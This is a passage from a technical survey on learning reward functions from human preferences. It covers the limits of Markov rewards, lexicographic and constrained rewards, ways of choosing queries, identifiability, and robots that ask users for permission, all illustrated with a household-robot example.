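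This explains why extra memory helps with some preferences and not with others. The rule about heating one room breaks only the fifth condition, since heating the bedroom is good or bad depending on what the robot did in the kitchen. The safety floor breaks independence. The user prefers B to C, but mixing each with A by a coin toss gives (0.925, 3) and (0.90, 10.5). Both meet the floor and the mixture with C is faster, so her preference reverses. The floor also breaks continuity. A ranks between B and C, yet any mixture of B and C falls below 0.9, however little C it contains, and so ranks below A. Bowling and colleagues find the same two failures in their own example. Even a reward with complete memory needs both conditions, so recording more of the history can't help.

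Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that expressing a goal as a Markov reward forces it to obey all five conditions, whether or not that is appropriate. Completeness rules out the view that some values, such as happiness and justice, have no common measure. Independence rules out the attitude to risk seen in the Allais paradox, where people value certainty more than any utility function over their winnings can explain.

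One objection is that the conditions describe rational preferences, so a person who violates them should reconsider. This is partly right about hard floors. A user who would turn down any number of errands to avoid a drop in safety from 0.900 to 0.899 has probably adopted a convenient rule, and would accept some trade-off if pressed. But the floor may come from a law or a hospital protocol, in which case the designer has no authority to relax it, even if the trade-off would be sensible.

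The defender can also point out that some reward function makes B optimal. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that any deterministic policy that doesn't change over time is optimal under some Markov reward. The simplest such reward gives 1 point whenever the agent does what the policy would do. But to write it, the designer must already know what B does in every state, so she has little need for reinforcement learning. Skalse and Abate prefer to require that the reward rank all policies correctly, because training in a complex environment seldom finds the best policy, and the reward has to favour the better of the imperfect policies that training does find. This standard is strict, since few users care about the order of two terrible policies. The paper's conclusion that Markov rewards can express almost none of these tasks depends on it, but the example with three policies needs only a much weaker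 standard.

### Asking people does not remove the limit

Asking people doesn't by itself capture a preference that a numeric reward function can't express, because the usual reward model fitted to their answers is also a Markov reward and has the same limit. Skalse and Abate conclude that most algorithms that learn rewards assume a form that many real preferences don't have.

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) shows how the limit can remain even with careful querying. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of chosen terms and asks people for preferences, with each answer ruling out some possible weights. If the user of the household robot prefers B to A, only values of w below 80 remain. If she then prefers B to C, no values remain, so there is no reward to train on, even though her answers honestly reflect what she wants.

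When no weights fit, the failure is at least visible. The calculation assumed that errands earn positive reward. An algorithm free to choose both weights could settle on −120 for a day without damage and −1 for an errand. A then scores −115, B −113 and C −122, which agrees with every answer the user would give about these three policies. Yet the robot that scores highest under this reward damages something every day and runs no errands. More questions would expose the absurdity, but then no weights would fit all the answers.

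A neural network has the same limitation if it gives each state and action a number and training adds those numbers up, because the argument about the two rooms doesn't depend on the form of k and b. Even if a thousand people all said they wanted exactly one warm room, the reward model would still misrank at least one of the four policies.

Combining several people's answers can produce preferences that no reward function fits. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example with three responses, where the first beats the second in two-thirds of comparisons, the second beats the third equally often, and the third beats the first equally often. This can happen even when each person is consistent. Three people who rank the responses 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2 produce exactly these figures. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a two-thirds majority requires a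 reward gap of about 0.69. The three gaps (first minus second, second minus third, third minus first) would then have to add up to 2.08, but for any three rewards they add up to zero. However detailed the reward model is, its best fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts a tie in every comparison.

Replacing the single Markov reward with something richer does help. The replacement could be a reward that depends on history, several rewards in order of priority, or a separate cost function with a limit, and an algorithm can learn these from people's answers too. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, solves the two-room problem with two scores. Each time the robot heats a room, it gains 1 on the first score and loses 1 on the second, and a policy is acceptable if the first totals at least 2 and the second at least −8. With a discount factor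 of 0.9, heating one room gives a first total of 4.7 or 5.3, depending on the room, while heating neither gives 0 and heating both gives 10. The second total is the negative of the first, so only the policies that heat one room meet both limits. Miura proves that enough scores and limits can separate any set of acceptable deterministic policies from the unacceptable ones, provided the two groups lead to different behaviour. The proof may use as many scores as there are unacceptable policies, which could be very many.

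Miura's scores and the user's floor of 0.9 are both written by hand. A designer can therefore express more than a single reward function can without asking anyone. She can also ask thousands of people and still end up with a single reward function.

### Learning an order of priorities from answers

*Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar, 2022) presents LORI, a method that uses queries to learn several reward functions in order of priority. A lower-priority function counts only if the higher ones show no significant difference between two options. This ordering is called lexicographic because dictionaries sort words in a similar way, by the first letter, then the second.

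LORI extends the Bradley–Terry model. For each reward function rᵢ, the probability that x is significantly better than y is

1 / (1 + exp(−αᵢ(rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(y) − εᵢ))),

where εᵢ is the smallest difference that counts as significant and αᵢ measures how consistent the answers are. With two reward functions, the probability that a person prefers x is

P(x wins on r₁) + P(no significant difference on r₁) × P(x wins on r₂).

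The algorithm adjusts the reward functions and the thresholds to make the recorded answers as probable as possible. Someone has to choose the number of aims but doesn't have to rank them beforehand. Hüyük and colleagues argue that a few aims are normally enough, because a fifth matters only when the first four are tied.

The researchers tested LORI on simulated cancer treatment. At each of 20 steps, a doctor gives or withholds chemotherapy, which shrinks the tumour but lowers the patient's white blood cell count. The doctors' first aim was to keep the average count at 5 or above, and their second was to keep the tumour small. The researchers generated 1,000 courses of treatment from simulated doctors who followed the best policy half the time and otherwise chose at random. A simulated expert compared 1,000 pairs of these courses. As a baseline, the researchers used an existing method, T-REX,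 to fit a single reward function to the same comparisons.

| | Single reward (T-REX) | Ordered rewards (LORI) | True best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| New comparisons predicted correctly | 89.1% | 92.4% | – |
| Expert prefers the resulting policy to the doctors' | 65.7% | 71.5% | 75.1% |

Both methods learned from the same answers to queries, so the gain comes from the richer form of reward. The single reward predicted answers almost as well as the ordered rewards, but it led to a clearly worse policy. The expert preferred the true best policy to that policy 82% of the time. Most pairs of treatments are easy to rank under either form, so predicting answers accurately is weak evidence that a reward model has captured a threshold.

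The experiment favours LORI because the simulated expert answered according to LORI's own model, with two ordered aims and significance thresholds. The results therefore show that the method can recover such priorities when they exist, but not that real oncologists have them. When the researchers generated the answers from a single reward function instead, LORI still did best, but by a smaller margin. The results also varied a good deal over the five repetitions, with the expert preferring LORI's policy to the single-reward one 69% of the time, plus or minus 15 points.

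Hüyük and colleagues also applied LORI to real decisions about liver transplants in the United States in 2019, with 4,070 patients and 3,942 organs. They described each possible match by need, meaning how soon the patient would die without a transplant, and benefit, meaning how many days of life the transplant would add. A single reward function fitted to these decisions treats one day of need as equal to about 1.6 days of benefit, however large the amounts. The rule LORI inferred instead puts need first. If two patients' needs differ by more than about 65 days, the patient in greater need gets the liver, however much the other would benefit. This fits the American system, which offers organs to the sickest patients first and lets doctors decline an offer and wait for a better match. Because the data are records of who received organs, not answers to queries, the example shows only that the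 method can find a priority in choices people have already made.

Thresholds can make the learned preferences circular, as Hüyük and colleagues show with three options. Suppose the second aim decides only when two options differ by less than 1 on the first. Option X scores −0.6 on the first aim and 2 on the second, Y scores 0 on both, and Z scores 0.6 and −2. X beats Y and Y beats Z on the second aim, because each pair differs by only 0.6 on the first. But Z beats X on the first aim, where they differ by 1.2. Each option loses to another, so there is no best choice among the three to train towards.

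People can also be allowed to decline to rank the options. Christiano and colleagues discarded such answers, but Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, take them as a sign that each option is better on a different aim, and use them to infer a separate reward for each aim. The designer must still say how many aims there are. The researchers prove that with two or more, any model that interprets the answers sensibly makes the fitting problem non-convex, so an algorithm may get stuck at a poor fit. Even a perfect fit gives a set of policies, none of which is better than another on every aim, and somebody still has to choose among them.

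## What an answer reveals about the reward

Suppose the household robot does not know how many minutes its user would give up to keep one metre of carpet clean. It asks whether it may cross a metre of carpet to save 4 minutes, and she refuses. It asks about saving 10 minutes, and she agrees. If she answers consistently, a clean metre is worth between 4 and 10 minutes to her. Asking about 7 minutes halves that range whichever way she answers, and two more questions, each at the midpoint of the remaining range, leave it 45 seconds wide.

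Another user refuses at 4 minutes, at 10, at 60 and at 600. Each refusal raises the lower bound on the exchange rate, but none gives an upper bound. A constraint produces this pattern of answers. The refusals can't prove that the user has a constraint, because the user might agree at 601 minutes, but the robot seldom needs proof. If no detour in the house takes more than 15 extra minutes, a refusal at 15 settles what the robot should do there. Asking the user directly whether the robot may ever cross the carpet would be quicker.

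An upper limit set in advance can hide the constraint. Suppose the designer has told the algorithm that the rate lies between 0 and 30 minutes. If the user always refuses, the algorithm keeps halving the range, asking about 15, 22.5 and then 26.25 minutes, and its estimate settles just below 30. The robot then assigns a large but finite penalty to something the user would never allow, and it will cross the carpet when the detour takes more than 30 minutes. If every answer is the same, the designer should suspect that the limit is wrong.

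### What different questions rule out

Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, use bound queries, which ask whether the reward for a given state and action is at least some number. They note that people find it extremely difficult to put exact numbers on the strength of their preferences, whereas a bound query needs only a yes or no. The number in the query may still be daunting, but decision analysts can turn the question into a choice called a standard gamble. For example, if the best possible outcome has a value of 1 and the worst 0, the user might choose between a dirty carpet for certain and a gamble that brings the best outcome with probability 0.7 and the worst otherwise. If she chooses the dirty carpet, its value to her is at least 0.7.

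| Query | Carpet example | What one answer rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Which of these two routes is better? | Weights that rank the two the other way |
| Ranking | Put these three routes in order | Weights that give any of the other five orders |
| Rating | Mark this route out of ten | Most values of the route's total reward, if the user applies the scale evenly |
| Bound | Is a clean metre worth at least 7 minutes? | Every value on one side of 7 |
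| Choice between reward functions | Which of these two sets of weights makes the robot behave better? | True rewards under which the rejected weights would have done better |
| Stated reason | Why did you prefer the detour? | Explanations that rest on some other feature |

If the answers contain errors, they make these possibilities less likely instead of ruling them out.

A few ratings can give as much information as many comparisons. Suppose the user rates a clean five-minute route 7 out of 10, a clean eight-minute route 5, and a two-minute route across the carpet 4. Three extra minutes lower the rating by 2 points, so a clean two-minute route would get a 9. The dirt therefore lowers the carpet route's rating by 5 points, as much as 7.5 extra minutes would. But if she had rated the carpet route 3, as she might on another day, the dirt would be equivalent to 9 extra minutes.

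People can also show the robot what to do by steering it. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) describes comparisons as more accurate than demonstrations but less informative. One demonstration gives a rough idea of all the weights at once. However, robot arms are awkward to steer, and people don't always want a machine to behave as they do. Drivers, for example, want autonomous cars to be less aggressive than they are themselves. Palan and colleagues therefore start with demonstrations and refine the result with queries. They ask people to rank three trajectories instead of just picking the best, because the order of the other two also carries information. In their study, 15 participants each spent about half an hour training a robot arm to reach for things, and they rated it as better at learning what they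 wanted than an arm trained on demonstrations alone.

A person can also choose between whole reward functions, judging each by the behaviour it produces. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) give the example of Alice, who wants a program to buy flights for her. She would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid a night flight. She adjusts the reward weights until the program picks the right flight from one list, then stops. Because the program never wrongly picked a night flight from that list, she forgot to penalise night flights, and the program buys one from the next list.

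Their method asks Alice to choose between two reward functions that both ignore stopovers. One leads to a $6 night flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither flight, but her choice of the $8 one shows that she dislikes flying at night. The method is informative because it has people compare second-rate options. Picking the best of ten reward functions gives one of ten possible answers, but comparing them in pairs can reveal their complete order, out of more than 3.6 million possible orders.

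Mindermann and colleagues tested this on simulated users. After as few as five small queries, the inferred reward led to better choices in new environments than a single pick from the full set of reward functions did, although the single pick gave the algorithm more information at the start. In another version, the user adjusts one or a few weights while the rest stay fixed, and sees how the behaviour changes. This is close to writing a reward by hand, except that the algorithm chooses which weights the user adjusts. Their work didn't test the queries on real people, so we don't yet know how well people judge a reward function by its results.

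A stated reason can distinguish between explanations that fit the same comparison. If the detour is both cleaner and quieter than the short route, a user who prefers it may dislike dirt, noise, or both. She can say which, assuming she knows her own reasons. She can also name something the designer left out, such as a cat asleep on the carpet, which she could not do by choosing between two clips. Listing such reasons in advance is a first step toward writing a rubric.

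Regan and Boutilier suggest another kind of query, in which people compare summaries that count the events that matter. The user might choose between two months, one with 300 errands and two dirty carpets, the other with 200 errands and no dirty carpets. Such summaries would suit rare events, such as crashes, better than video clips do.

### Choosing the next question

If only one rate is unknown, an obvious choice is to ask about the middle of its range. Choosing questions for a reward function with dozens of unknown numbers requires a rule, and a good rule accounts for what the robot will do with the answers.

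Regan and Boutilier use a criterion called minimax regret. The regret of a policy is the return it loses compared with the best policy. Its maximum regret is the largest such loss under any reward function that fits the answers so far:

maximum regret of π = max over r of [V(best policy for r) − V(π)],

where π is the policy, r is a reward function that remains possible, and V is the expected return under r. The robot follows the policy with the smallest maximum regret.

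Suppose a clean metre is worth between 4 and 10 minutes, and the detour takes 6 extra minutes. Crossing could be worse than the detour by up to 4 minutes (if the rate is 10), and the detour could be worse than crossing by up to 2 (if the rate is 4), so the robot takes the detour to limit its worst-case loss. Asking whether the rate is above 7 halves the range but may not settle the route, since a rate between 4 and 7 could favour either one. Asking whether it is above 6 does settle the route. If the detour took 12 extra minutes, the robot should cross whatever the user said, so it would have no reason to ask.

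Regan and Boutilier's rule for picking questions is a rough version of this. For each reward value, they multiply the remaining range by how often the robot's policy, or the strongest rival to it, would collect that reward. They then ask about the midpoint of the range with the highest product. In random problems with 50 unknown reward values, finding a provably optimal policy took fewer than 100 queries on average, and finding a nearly optimal one took fewer than 50.

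It did this while leaving most of the reward unknown. The combined width of the ranges fell only to 68% of its original size. A rule that always asked about the widest range cut the total to 16% but reduced regret more slowly. In a larger task, which divided computing resources between two servers, regret fell almost to zero after 200 queries, which involved only 12% of the 900 state-action pairs. So a designer who wants good behaviour in one known setting doesn't need to ask about most of the exchange rates, but those rates may matter when the setting changes.

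All these answers came from a simulation that used the true reward and had no errors. Regan and Boutilier also acknowledge that people may confuse the reward for a state with the value of what it leads to, and their bound queries do not guard against this.

Many later methods choose the query with the highest expected information gain, which is the amount by which an answer should reduce uncertainty about the weights. If all rates between 4 and 10 are equally likely, a question about 7 yields one bit of information, because either answer is equally likely. A question about 5 yields only about 0.65 bits, because the algorithm can usually guess the answer. Unpredictability is not enough by itself, though. Nobody can predict which of two nearly identical clips the user will choose, but that is because she is guessing. The formula therefore subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if the algorithm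 already knew the weights:

information gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer given w),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and w is a possible set of weights. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) describes the ideal query in similar terms, as a balance between similarity and distinctness that lets people choose reliably.

Some information about the reward weights never affects a decision. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) presents a method that asks clinicians to compare medical outcomes and picks the questions that should reveal most about the treatment effect, averaged over the patients concerned. The outcomes come from real patients, so the clinicians judge realistic cases. When the reward model is a neural network, calculating how much a question should reveal requires a sample of plausible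 networks. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) offers an efficient way to draw that sample. Christiano and colleagues instead trained several networks and looked for disagreement among their predictions.

Queries can also target what earlier teaching missed. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, describe a user who shows a robot how to carry coffee. She keeps the cup away from a laptop but pays little attention to how close it comes to a person. Their algorithm detects this from her demonstrations. It keeps its estimate for the laptop, discards its estimate for the person, and treats an apple on the table as irrelevant. The next queries concentrate on the distance from people and come with a message to focus on it when answering. In simulation, correcting the estimates beat the standard method by up to 30.8% when queries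 were few. In a user study, the correction and the message each improved the learned reward, and using both improved it more.

However, the method could miss a constraint. A language model labels some features irrelevant to the task, and the algorithm pushes their weights towards zero. When the algorithm shows the message, it also assumes that the user ignores every feature the message leaves out. If the user does care about the apple, the algorithm will probably treat her objection as a statement about people.

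### Cutting down the space of weights

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, by Shi and Knox, extends halving to many weights at once. With n reward terms, each possible set of weights is a point in n-dimensional space, and an answer rules out every point on one side of a flat surface through the origin. The method constructs two outcomes for which this surface cuts through the centre of the remaining region, so either answer removes a large part of it.

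The number of comparisons the method needs grows in proportion to n log κ, where n is the number of reward terms and κ = nR/ε. R is the radius of the region at the start, and ε is the error the designer will tolerate in the weights. For five terms, a radius of 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, κ is 500 and n log₂ κ is about 45. Reducing the tolerance to 0.001 raises this to about 61, while doubling the number of terms at the original tolerance raises it to about 100. The actual number of questions is a constant multiple of these figures, so it grows more slowly with precision than with the number of terms.

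The method builds its outcomes from scratch, so it can present any hypothetical choice, and the designer can round the figures to make them easier to read. The guarantee assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum and that the person answers consistently. One careless answer could permanently rule out the true weights. Shi and Knox report no experiments.

The method also can't detect that its assumptions have failed, because it skips any question whose answer follows from earlier ones. In the earlier example of a safety floor, the question about policies B and C exposed a contradiction, but this method would have skipped that question once the user had preferred B to A. Including a few redundant questions would test the assumptions with little extra effort.

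### Six questions in invented settings

Clips recorded in one environment can reveal only the preferences that matter there. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lets the algorithm choose the environment too. The algorithm picks several very different sets of reward weights that remain plausible, works out the best behaviour under each, and finds the pair of behaviours that should yield the most information. It repeats this search in invented environments, where a grass path might become gravel, and shows the user the most informative pair it finds.

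Tung and colleagues tested CRED on 25 people from a university campus, who answered six queries for each of two tasks. In one, a robot arm moved across a cluttered tabletop, and in the other, a delivery robot chose a route over different kinds of ground. They compared CRED with a method that showed random trajectories in random environments and another that showed variations on the robot's current best guess. The table gives the median results, where a correlation of 1 means the learned reward matches the true one perfectly.

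| | CRED | Random trajectories | Variations on best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with true reward, table task | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with true reward, delivery task | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Ease of choosing (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Mental workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

CRED's advantage was statistically significant in every comparison except accuracy on the table task against random trajectories. Random trajectories had performed about as well as CRED in simulated deliveries, but real people found them harder to interpret. A simulated user answers a confusing question as reliably as a clear one, so simulations probably overstate the performance of methods that generate confusing questions.

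The researchers told participants to keep the arm away from electronics and the delivery robot off asphalt, and mentioned that grass might use more energy. The researchers then turned these instructions into exact weights, such as −5 for asphalt and −2 for grass, and treated those as the true reward. The study therefore measures how well six answers convey someone else's aim, not the participants' own preferences. Some of the shortfall in the delivery task may come from the choice of weights rather than from the queries.

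### What comparisons leave open

Even unlimited answers may not single out one reward function. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyses which ambiguities remain for different kinds of data and when they matter. An ambiguity does no harm if every reward function that fits the answers leads to the same policy.

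Consistent answers determine only the ratios between the reward's weights, not its scale. This is harmless when the learned reward is used alone, but a designer who wants to add a handwritten penalty for broken vases can't tell whether 5 points is a lot. The Bradley–Terry model produces a scale, but it treats inconsistency as a sign of weak preference. As a result, a user who clicks carefully will seem to care more about everything than one who clicks carelessly.

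*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proves that some of the remaining ambiguities change the best policy. In one example, an agent can stay safe for a reward of 0, or take an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10. Anyone who compares the outcomes prefers the win to safety and safety to the loss, whether the win is worth 9 or 11. But the gamble is better than staying safe on average only if the win is worth more than 10. Comparisons of outcomes can settle this only if people answer somewhat inconsistently, because the frequencies of their answers then indicate how strong their preferences are. A question about the gamble itself can also settle it.

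Another case is a constant added to the reward at every step. If two clips are equally long, the constant changes both totals equally and does not affect the comparison. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches its goal, where the run ends. If 2 points are added to every step, it gains 1 point per step and does best by never reaching the goal, yet both reward functions fit the same answers. In grid tasks of this kind, Knox and colleagues found that the usual way of fitting rewards performed catastrophically until they added a stopgap. They suggest that this problem may be why researchers often give every run a fixed length. The carpet questions avoid it because they compare routes of different lengths. If each clip is only one step long, the answers also give no information about the discount factor, which can decide whether the robot crosses the carpet.

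Answers also reveal nothing about behaviour that the queries never show. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't infer the weight of a feature absent from the training environment. If no clip contains a vase, the weight on vases stays where the algorithm's starting assumptions put it. Inventing environments helps, but only with things the designer thought to vary.

A feature missing from the model can do more damage, because the algorithm may become certain of a wrong reward. Mindermann and colleagues gave a simulated user a reward that depended on combinations of features. An algorithm that could consider only weighted sums of the features grew confident but still chose badly in new environments. Once it could consider combinations, simple queries were enough to infer a reward with hundreds of combinations. In the carpet example, the user may refuse the short route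 because of the cat. If the model has no term for cats, the algorithm will attribute her refusals to the carpet, and the robot will avoid every carpet but disturb the cat wherever else it sleeps.

### How people judge a clip

The reward an algorithm infers from people's answers depends on its model of how they choose, and the usual model assumes that they compare the total reward within each clip. Knox and colleagues question this with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is certain to crash, but the clip ends before it does. In the second, the car starts out in danger of crashing and escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward, yet most people would presumably prefer the second.

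Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret, meaning how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best available. (Regan and Boutilier apply the same word to a whole policy.) When actions have predictable results,

regret = V(start) − [reward in the clip + V(end)],

where V is the highest return still achievable from that state. Suppose a crash costs 100 points and a scrape costs 5. The first car starts safe, with a V of 0, and ends with a V of −100, so its regret is 100. The second car can do no better than a scrape from where it starts, so its V is −5. It loses 5 points and ends safe, and its regret is 0.

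Knox and colleagues prove that if people judge clips by regret, unlimited answers determine which policies are best, even when the discount factor is unknown. The clips with no regret are those that contain only best actions, and knowing those actions is enough to identify the best policies. They also collected preferences about a simulated delivery task from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The regret model predicted these preferences better than the summed-reward model did, and the rewards fitted with it led to better policies.

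However, the regret model assumes that people can recognise the best action, which is less plausible when they lack expertise. It also ignores luck, so it treats buying a lottery ticket as a mistake even when the ticket wins. In tasks that involve chance, people may judge by the outcome, the decision, or both.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that many systems fit answers from real people as if those people had judged by summed reward, although they seem closer to judging by regret. The fitted numbers then measure how much worse each action is than the best one available, which depends on the surroundings. For example, the robot should cross the carpet only if the detour around it is long, so numbers learned in a house with a short detour would mislead it in a house with a long one.

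### Getting people to fit the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to change how people answer to fit the preference model, instead of changing the model to fit people. Participants learned the rules of a delivery game, in which a vehicle loses a point for every move and earns 50 for reaching its goal. They then chose between pairs of paths. Some saw the summed reward or the regret of each path, some learned to calculate one of these figures, and some were asked a differently worded question. The table shows whether each group's answers moved towards the intended model, compared with a control group.

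| Intervention | People per group | Towards summed reward | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the figures | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training in one game, answers in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Slightly | Not significantly |
| Rewording, in a game with chance | 10 | Not tested | Not significantly |

Showing people the figures works only if the researchers already know the reward, so it tests only whether the approach can work in principle. Training is practical, but it tires people. Participants who learned to calculate regret and then had to master a second game reported more trouble concentrating than those who learned to calculate summed reward. There was also less room for improvement, since untrained people already came fairly close to judging by regret.

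The researchers asked the control group, "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage answers based on summed reward, they asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", and to encourage answers based on regret, they asked which path "reflects better decision-making". In the game with chance, they also asked which path people would prefer to start with. This question was meant to make people count good luck as well as good decisions, but the only significant shift was towards regret.

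Answers that fitted the intended model usually led to a better learned reward. In the original game, however, people who were trained to judge by summed reward learned to do so, but the reward fitted to their answers was worse than the one fitted to the control group's answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to ambiguities in summed reward.

The groups were small, and the statistical tests compare individual answers. Ten people who answer 50 questions each do not provide 500 independent observations, so the significance levels overstate the evidence. The participants also applied a reward the researchers had taught them. People with preferences of their own may be harder to steer, or may change their minds about what they want when the question changes.

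The wording of a question could matter for safety. People asked about immediate outcomes are more likely to favour the car that has not yet hit the wall, while people asked about decisions are more likely to favour the car that escaped with a scrape. Better wording can't help people who have misjudged the danger, but it takes almost no effort to try. A designer can test it by asking the same people both questions about clips that end just before an accident.

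## Expressing safety constraints through queries

If a user refuses to let the robot cross the carpet, however much time it would save, the designer can treat her refusal as a penalty or a constraint. A penalty subtracts points for a dirty carpet, so a large enough gain elsewhere outweighs it. A constraint limits how much dirt the robot may cause, regardless of the gain.

A robot that asks people about safety may still treat damage as a penalty to weigh against other goals, rather than as something forbidden. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes a robot that asks about side effects, such as broken vases, and learns to predict which actions cause mild or severe damage. People's answers determine which actions are penalized, but the researchers set the penalties at 5 points for mild damage and 10 for severe damage. The robot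 also loses 1 point for each step it takes. Breaking a vase on a hard floor counts as severe damage, so it carries the same penalty as ten extra steps. To maximize its reward, the robot should break the vase if that saves eleven steps.

A penalty does have one advantage over a strict ban. In two of the four simulated tasks, the robot can't reach its goal without doing some damage, so a ban would rule out every route. With a penalty, the robot takes the least harmful one.

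### A price that changes during training

A constrained Markov decision process, the standard formulation, adds one or more cost functions to the reward function. A cost function gives each state and action a number for harm, and training looks for the policy π that solves

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J_R is the expected return, J_C is the expected total cost and d is the limit. In general, no single reward function can express such a limit for every policy.

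Most algorithms of this kind enforce the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, written λ, which acts as a price on harm. The agent trains on its reward minus λ times its cost, and after each round the algorithm updates the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (J_C(π) − d)),

where η sets the size of the update. The price rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below, but never drops under zero.

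In the earlier example of a safety floor, policy A damages something on 5% of days and runs 1 errand a day, B does damage on 10% of days and runs 5 errands, and C does damage on 15% of days and runs 20. Suppose the limit is 10% and η is 1,000. At a penalty weight of 0, the robot chooses C, which exceeds the limit by 0.05, so the weight rises by 50 each round. At 150, C still scores highest (20 − 150 × 0.15 = −2.5). At 200, A scores highest (1 − 200 × 0.05 = −9, against −10 for C), and because A is 0.05 below the limit, the weight falls back to 150.

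From then on the robot alternates between A and C, and the weight moves back and forth across 190, the value at which the two policies tie, which the designer never had to find. Over time, the robot gets the same averages as in the earlier coin toss between A and C, and its 10.5 errands a day are the most the limit allows. The best policy under a constraint may have to involve chance, as the coin toss does, whereas an ordinary reward function always has a best policy that doesn't.

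In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) tested how easily a designer could get the same result with fixed penalties. They trained a simulated video-game character to reach a goal under three requirements: look at a marker 90% of the time, stay off lava 99% of the time, and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty sizes for each requirement, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward, in every combination. With the marker requirement alone, all seven runs met it and many also did well at reaching the goal. With the marker and lava requirements, only 2 of 49 runs met both and performed well. With all three, none of the 343 runs did.

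Testing seven values per penalty is a coarse search, so the right combination may lie between the values tested. A patient designer would also use earlier results to narrow the search, though each attempt means training another agent.

With constraints, the designer sets limits on unwanted behaviours instead of penalties for them. Roy and colleagues make these limits easy to choose by giving a cost of 1 to every step that shows an unwanted behaviour and 0 to every other step. The average cost is then the fraction of time the agent spends on that behaviour, so "off the lava 99% of the time" becomes a limit of 0.01. Other researchers used costs that had no such meaning, so they had to train an agent without constraints to find out what a typical cost was.

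If the agent takes a long time to discover how to meet a requirement, the multiplier for that requirement can grow so large that training becomes unstable. Roy and colleagues therefore scale the multipliers so that they and the weight on the main task add up to 1. With many constraints, this can leave the main task almost no weight, so they suggest treating success at the task as one more constraint. A multiplier also rises only after the agent has exceeded the limit, so the agent usually breaks the constraint many times before learning to respect it, which is acceptable in a simulator but not in a house.

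The designer can do all of this without queries if she knows the limits and can write a program that detects each behaviour. Queries become useful when she doesn't know what the user would object to, or can't express it in code.

### Asking permission

Zhang and colleagues consider a robot that knows its surroundings but doesn't know which changes to them its user minds. The robot sorts the features of the house into three groups. It knows it may change free features, such as its own position, and must never change locked ones. The rest are unknown, and it treats them as locked until the user says otherwise. It then plans the fastest route that never enters a state in which a locked or unknown feature has changed. This is a hard constraint, so the robot won't violate it no matter how much time that would save.

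In the full version of the carpet example, the robot can also reach the switch through a room with boxes. Only the user knows whether the boxes hold something fragile. Suppose that a long detour changes nothing, and that the routes take the following times.

| Route | Unknown features it changes | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Across the carpet | Carpet | 2 |
| Past the first box | First box, inner door | 4 |
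| Past the second box | Second box, inner door | 5 |
| Around both boxes | Inner door | 7 |
| Long detour | None | 12 |

The house also contains a third box and another closed door, but the robot does not need to ask about them, because the best route leaves them unchanged whatever the person answers. The 2018 algorithm finds the features worth asking about by planning the best route, locking the features that route changes, planning again, and so on. In this example, it needs to plan for only 5 of the 16 combinations of permissions for the four features worth asking about.

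The robot may interrupt the user once to ask about a fixed number of features, say two. It picks the question with the smallest maximum regret, where maximum regret is the most time the robot could lose by not having asked a better question.

- If it asks about the carpet and the inner door, the worst case is that the user would permit only the door and the first box. The robot learns about the door, takes 7 minutes instead of 4, and loses 3.
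- If it asks about the first box and the inner door, the worst case is that she would permit only the carpet. The robot takes 12 minutes instead of 2 and loses 10.
- If it asks about the carpet and the first box, the worst case is again that she would permit only the door and the first box. Permission to move the box is useless without the door, so the robot takes 12 minutes instead of 4 and loses 8.

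No other pair does better than the carpet and the door, so the robot asks about those.

Zhang and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,500 random layouts of a six-by-six grid with ten carpets. It found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, in much less time. A greedy method, which builds its question step by step, did nearly as well when the robot could ask about only a few carpets. It fell furthest behind when the robot could ask about four carpets out of ten that mattered. No people took part, so the experiment doesn't show whether users can answer the questions.

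This design's most useful safety property is that a badly chosen question does no harm. The robot's final route must still avoid everything the user hasn't permitted, so a designer can use a rough, fast method to choose questions and risk only a slower route. With a learned penalty, a poor choice of questions can lead to damage. Anand and Saisubramanian's robot begins by assuming that none of its actions has side effects, and its users have to correct it. If they never answer, it may keep causing side effects, whereas a robot that avoids everything not yet permitted is only overcautious.

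### When the robot knows no safe route

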